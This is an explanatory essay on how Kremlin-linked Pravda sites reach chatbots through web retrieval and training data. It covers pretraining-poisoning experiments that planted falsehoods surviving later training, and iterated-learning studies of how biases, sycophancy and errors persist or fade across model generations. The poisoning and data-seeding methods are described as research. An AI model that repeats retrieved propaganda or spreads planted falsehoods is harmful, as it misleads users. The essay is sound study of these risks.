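The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state media and similar material. It had about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Because few people visit the sites, many observers think they are aimed mainly at AI systems.

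The network's best-known effect may have little to do with training. In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, as The Decoder describes. The chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. Many chatbots search the web before answering, and they can repeat a false article they find there without having been trained on it. NewsGuard described the network's strategy as "infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots, in a passage quoted by Meduza (2025). The Alliance for Securing Democracy presents the same test as evidence about training data, but it can't be evidence of that unless the testers turn off web search.

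*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked at training more directly. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. The archive held only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024, but about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share, since each monthly release contains around two billion items.

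To find out whether such material reaches a model's parameters, DFRLab gave the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 the first sentence of known articles and let it continue. This model has no web search. It also has no training data after December 2023, which is too early for most Pravda articles, so the researchers used older propaganda:

- The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.
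- It couldn't reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed them.
- It couldn't reproduce articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms. Those pages load their text through JavaScript, which the archive's crawler doesn't run, so it had saved empty pages.

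The RT result shows only that the model memorised a piece of propaganda, since a model can recite a text, such as a novel, without treating it as true. DFRLab didn't test whether the model treats the laboratories as real when it answers ordinary questions. Its prediction that Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future models therefore goes beyond its evidence, though the risk is greater on subjects that few other sources cover.

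In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how planted falsehoods affect a model's answers. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from planted conversations in which an assistant answered comparison questions falsely, for example by saying that California is larger than Texas. They then trained the models to be helpful and harmless chatbots. Even after this training, the poisoned models preferred the false answers to reworded questions more often than models pretrained on clean data did.

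This shows that consistent falsehoods can survive both competition from ordinary web text and later training. But 0.1% of the data is about 100 million tokens, concentrated on a short list of comparisons and written in the same format as the later test. Real propaganda covers many subjects and makes up a much smaller share of the archive. The number of other texts that discuss the same claim probably matters most, and no one has measured that for the Pravda network.

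Propaganda can also reach training data through more reputable sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that users of X add to misleading posts. A filter that blocks the Pravda sites would miss a claim that an editor had copied from them into Wikipedia.

A developer can stop a chatbot from retrieving a propaganda site by blocking the address. DFRLab argues that once a model has learned the content, the only remedy is to retrain it from scratch. That seems too pessimistic, since training on a few thousand documents is often enough to replace a true belief with a false one, and the same method should also work to replace a false belief with a true one. The developer would first have to know which false claims the model had learned.

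## What happens to content that is learned and passed on many times?

A false claim that a model has learned can end up in the training data of later models. People publish text that chatbots wrote, crawlers collect it, and developers train new models on it. Developers also deliberately train models on the output of earlier ones. Both are cases of iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous one's output. Researchers first studied iterated learning to explain how languages change as each generation learns them from the one before.

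### A chain that ends at the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends if its learners follow the rules of probability. Every learner starts with the same prior, the probability of each hypothesis before seeing any data. The learner sees data, uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities to the posterior, picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior, and produces data for the next learner. After enough generations, the probability that a learner holds a hypothesis equals its prior probability, whatever the first learner saw.

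Take the past tense of "wring". Suppose learners consider two hypotheses, the regular "wringed" with a prior of 0.7 and the irregular "wrung" with a prior of 0.3. Speakers use the form they believe in 80% of the time, and each learner hears the verb just once. A learner who hears "wringed" gives the regular form a probability of

$$\frac{0.7\times0.8}{0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2}=0.903,$$

and a learner who hears "wrung" gives it 0.368. If the first speaker believes in "wrung", the next learner adopts the regular form with a probability of 0.8 × 0.368 + 0.2 × 0.903, or 0.475. The probability is 0.628 in the following generation, then 0.677, and it tends to 0.7.

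It stops there because the changes in each direction balance. A learner whose teacher believes in "wrung" switches to "wringed" with a probability of 0.475, and a learner whose teacher believes in "wringed" switches to "wrung" with a probability of 0.204. Griffiths and Kalish show that the long-run probability of the regular form is then

$$\frac{0.475}{0.475+0.204}=0.7.$$

More data slows this process but doesn't change where it ends. If each learner hears the verb five times, the probability of "wringed" is 0.14 after one generation, but it reaches 0.63 after ten and still tends to 0.7. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) describe the same result as learners eventually being taught nothing they don't already know. They prove that a chain can avoid this if training sessions slowly get longer from one generation to the next.

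The theorem assumes that every learner has the same prior and learns from one predecessor. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) found that the link between the prior and the outcome is less direct when people learn from several others, as a language model does.

### Picking the likeliest hypothesis

The result also changes if learners always adopt the most probable hypothesis instead of picking one at random. In the original example, hearing either form is enough to outweigh the prior, so such a learner adopts the form they heard, and the preference for the regular form has no effect. Starting from "wrung", the probability of "wringed" is 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392 in the first three generations, and it tends to 0.5.

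With slightly different data, the same preference has a very large effect:

| What each learner hears | Long-run probability of "wringed" if learners sample | If learners pick the likeliest form |
|---|---|---|
| One use, matching the speaker's belief 80% of the time | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Two uses, each matching 80% of the time | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| One use, matching 60% of the time | 0.7 | 1 |

In the second row, a learner who hears one of each form falls back on the prior, which favours "wringed". In the third, hearing "wrung" once isn't enough to overcome the prior, so every learner adopts "wringed". This happens whenever the speaker's words match their belief less than 70% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish likewise find that the amount and accuracy of the data matter for learners of this kind, although the prior still has a strong influence.

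### How people change what they pass on

People seem to change what they pass on to fit their own expectations. In *Iterated Learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007), each participant learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Whatever relationship the first participant had seen, the answers converged within a few generations on the one people find easiest to learn, in which one quantity rises in proportion to the other.

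A single learner can also make inconsistent input more regular. In 2005, Carla Hudson Kam and Elissa Newport taught people an invented language in which small words similar to "the" appeared unpredictably. Adults tended to reproduce the inconsistency, roughly matching the frequencies in their input, while children tended to impose a rule.

Their 2009 follow-up is closer to the problem of scattered and coherent errors. When many rare forms competed with one common form, adults also used the common form almost all the time. With only a few competitors, they again reproduced the mixture. Adults learned rare forms well when each had its own consistent context, so rarity alone doesn't explain the difference. The competing forms weren't false, but the result suggests that people, too, find scattered alternatives harder to keep than predictable ones.

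In a 2008 study by Simon Kirby and colleagues, participants learned an invented language for describing moving coloured shapes, and the next participant learned from their answers. The languages became easier to learn, but in some chains of learners this was because a few words came to cover many meanings. When the researchers removed ambiguous words before passing a language on, the languages instead developed reusable parts for features such as colour and movement. In 2015, Kirby and other colleagues had pairs of people communicate in an invented language. Some pairs kept communicating with each other, while in other cases each new pair first learned the language from the previous pair. Useful structure developed only in the second case, where people had to both learn the language and communicate with it. These studies suggest that being easy to learn isn't enough to keep a language informative,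 and the same could be true of other content.

### Passing text between models

The simplest chains of language models leave the parameters unchanged and pass text from one prompt to the next. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) used such chains to infer GPT-4's prior expectations. In one task, the model received the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads. A program then simulated ten new flips from that estimate for the next round. After 12 rounds, most estimates were near 0 or 1, even though the chains had started at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. People's estimates follow a similar pattern.

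A learner that reported exactly the proportion it saw would also drift to 0 or 1, so this result doesn't have to mean that GPT-4 prefers one-sided coins. If ten flips all come up heads, the learner's estimate is 1, and from then on the program produces only heads. Exact frequency matching therefore preserves a mixture only if each generation passes on enough data. If two contradictory claims are equally common and each generation passes on a small sample, one of them will eventually disappear by chance.

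*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested how ordinary text changes as language models pass it on. Each chain used copies of one of six models, including GPT-4o mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The first copy received one of 20 texts written by people. It rephrased the text, continued it or wrote a new one inspired by it, then passed the result to the next copy, which did the same, for 50 steps. The researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were.

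They were looking for attractors, values that a chain approaches from many starting points. For each property, they fitted a line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

$$\text{final}=I+s\times\text{initial}.$$

If the slope $s$ is between −1 and 1, repeatedly feeding the output back in leads to $I/(1-s)$. For example, if the final score is 0.08 plus a fifth of the initial score, the chain settles at 0.1. The attractor's strength is $1-s$, so it is 1 if the starting text makes no difference and 0 if the differences between starting texts are fully preserved.

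Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and quickly fell to almost zero. Attraction was weakest when the models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, and strongest when they could continue it freely. The endpoint also depended on the model. Texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o mini. Measuring only one step could be misleading, because Mistral 7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at first, but more after nine steps.

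None of these measurements assesses whether the content is true. Perez and colleagues cite earlier work in which chains of models strongly favoured factual information, and other work in which the chains shared human biases towards gender stereotypes and threatening content. A model's expectations can favour accurate content on one subject and a familiar stereotype on another.

### When a small bias takes over

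Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, argue that repeated learning amplifies the biases of language models. They assume that each model in effect picks the most likely hypothesis, so the chain should settle on one that the prior favours, out of those that pass any filter between generations. But this can't hold for every such chain, because in the first row of the table on "wringed", learners who pick the most likely form never settle on either one.

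Their experiments do show amplification in particular cases. In one, models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku saw examples of objects that might turn on a light, then wrote a rule for what each object did and used it to produce examples for the next round. The researchers renamed one object "screen" and added an unrelated instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment, which made the models more likely to write that the screen left the light off. When there was little evidence that the light was on, the probability of the "off" answer rose to almost 1 at five of the six bias strengths they tested.

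Accuracy also fell. Without a filter, the final rules explained an average of 4.8–6.4 of the eight original examples, depending on the model. When a program checked each rule against those examples and reported the mistakes, the average was 6.5–7.7. Letting the models check their own rules also helped, with averages of 6.6–7.0 for the three models that could follow the instructions.

The check did not remove the bias about the screen. With the program's help, 30–100% of the final rules had the screen off, compared with 20–90% without it. The original examples fitted either answer, so comparing a rule with them could not show which was right. This kind of check removes errors that conflict with its evidence, but a false claim that fits the evidence can still spread.

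In a second task, models invented acronyms, and later models learned from their output. The share of acronyms that were common words rose, often to more than 90%, but stayed at 50% or below when the researchers passed on only uncommon ones. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 repeatedly on its own answers, which another model ranked for helpfulness. The answers kept getting longer, but grew much less when the researchers told the ranking model to prefer concise ones.

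Chains of small neural networks can behave similarly. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) discusses simulations on the meanings of words such as "many" and "some", in which a weak learning bias grew over 300 generations. The simplicity bias in a single training run could therefore matter more when networks learn from one another.

### Training models on their own text

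Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety when models train on the output of earlier models. Rare content tends to disappear first. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) gives an example from earlier machine translation experiments. The systems favoured the masculine French "président" over the feminine "présidente", and repeated training eliminated the feminine plural "présidentes", which was correct but rare.

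*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested whether the research on human languages explains what disappears and in what order. The researchers used Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. That copy then wrote the passages for the next generation. Since every generation started from the same parameters, only the text carried changes forward.

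Their main measure was compositional structure, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. For example, two sentences about different people handing over different gifts raise the score if they share the same grammar. Some chains passed on all of their text, while others kept 70% of it, chosen either at random or by quality:

| Starting text and filter (Llama 2) | Structure at the start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
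|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary text, random 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, best 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Artificially regular text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Without a filter, the structure score rose and then fell. Mistral showed the same pattern, going from 0.41 to 0.48 and then to 0.34. Only the quality filter kept the score up. Guo and colleagues interpret the rise and fall as the same pattern found in the human experiments, where pressure to be learnable organises a language at first but makes it degenerate if nobody has to communicate with it.

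Ordinary text contains irregularities, so the early rise could just mean that the models were removing noise. Guo and colleagues therefore started another chain from text with no irregular forms (last row of the table). They still saw a rise, but it was only 0.02, while the five runs that started from ordinary text differed by up to 0.04 at generation 10. The later decline is much clearer than this early rise. Each condition had only five runs, and no other group is known to have repeated the experiment.

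The models also replaced correct irregular forms with regular ones. In the unfiltered Llama 2 chain, the share of regular verb forms in English rose from 62% to 87%. Forms such as "wringed" appeared by generation 3, while the much more common "went" lasted until generation 10. With the quality filter, the share still rose to 71%. Among sentence patterns, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions were among the first to disappear.

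Facts that are exceptions to a rule might be lost in the same way. A chain might keep the rule that a country's capital is its largest city but lose the fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital, unless enough texts mention it. But Guo and colleagues didn't measure factual accuracy, and their results for verbs can't show how often such facts are lost.

### Most traits don't grow

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that repeated training rarely makes a model's biases, such as a false belief or bad habit, stronger in each generation. They gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or pessimism about Nvidia's stock, and then trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. As in Guo's experiment, each new model usually started from the original parameters.

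The traits mostly persisted or faded. Of 270 runs that used documents, with models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, only 12 showed amplification. A trait counted as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points out of 100 above the first trained model's. Small changes in the amount of data could reverse the result. With 24 initial examples of superstitious optimism, the trait grew in some runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, but with 26 it faded almost to zero. When traits did grow, the text usually became less coherent, and one model ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

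This outcome fits the theorem by Griffiths and Kalish better than it fits a general law of amplification. If the original model gives a trait a low probability, each fresh copy should make the trait fade back towards that level. Passing on more data should slow the fading, as it does in the "wrung" example. In Roe's experiments, larger datasets did preserve traits better, in one case for at least 20 cycles.

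The main exception was preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. When each cycle continued from the previous model's parameters and favoured the latest model's answers over the original model's, traits often grew until they reached an extreme. They mostly stopped growing when each cycle started again from the original model. When training continues from the previous model, each learner inherits the earlier changes, so the prior shifts from cycle to cycle.

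These results are only partly reassuring about planted falsehoods. A developer who starts each model afresh doesn't necessarily strengthen a false claim by including some text from the last model, but the claim can persist for many generations if enough text repeats it. Roe and colleagues also used far less data than pretraining does, and the traits they studied were mostly attitudes and styles rather than factual claims.

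### When does a true claim survive?

The theorem holds regardless of which hypothesis is true. "Wrung" is correct, but the chain moves towards "wringed" because the learners expect regular verbs. If they expected irregular ones, the same process would protect the correct form. Likewise, a chain of models will tend to preserve accurate content only where the models already assign it high probability.

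The way models produce text can add another bias. Suppose each model matches the frequencies in its training data exactly but generates text at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likelier answers. If 60% of the first texts repeat one popular misconception and 40% give the truth, the misconception's share rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over the next three generations. In the earlier example with ten scattered errors, the truth rises from 50% to 91% in one generation and to 99.9% in the next. Repeated learning can therefore remove scattered falsehoods and entrench coherent ones, even though each model treats both kinds the same way.

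Fresh evidence can stop a chain from drifting all the way to its prior. In the original "wring" example, each learner could also hear the verb once from someone outside the chain who knows that "wrung" is correct and says it 80% of the time. If learners sample their hypotheses, the long-run probability of "wringed" then falls from 0.7 to 0.5. With three such examples per generation, it falls to 0.23. Guo and colleagues cite work in which keeping the accumulated earlier data instead of replacing it with new model output protected against collapse.

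Later learners must also receive enough of what earlier ones found out. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, simulated learners who each saw one new piece of evidence and passed a compressed version of their beliefs to the next generation. When communication was good, their knowledge grew steadily. When communication was very limited, they ended up knowing less than a learner who started from scratch. Learning selectively from successful members of the previous generation partly made up for poor communication.

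A similar loss occurs when current AI agents hand over their work. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested six models on 56 small text games with hidden rules. In each chain of eight agents, each agent played one round and left the next a note of up to 300 characters. Compared with a single agent that played eight rounds and kept its full history, the chains lost 19–48% of what the models gained from experience.

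Most of the damage came from summarising earlier summaries, rather than from the notes being short. In the games with the largest losses, letting each agent write its note from the full record of earlier rounds, with the same length limit, recovered 70–82% of the loss. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes then contained 47% of a game's rules, up from 24%. This suggests that new models should learn from original documents where possible, rather than from other models' retellings.

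A filter can also preserve accuracy, but only if it selects for it. The quality filter used by Guo and colleagues tested whether another model could answer questions from a passage, whether the passage was consistent, and whether its meaning survived summarising. None of these tests checked whether the passage was true, so a clear and consistent hoax could pass all three, while a muddled account of a real event would be rejected.
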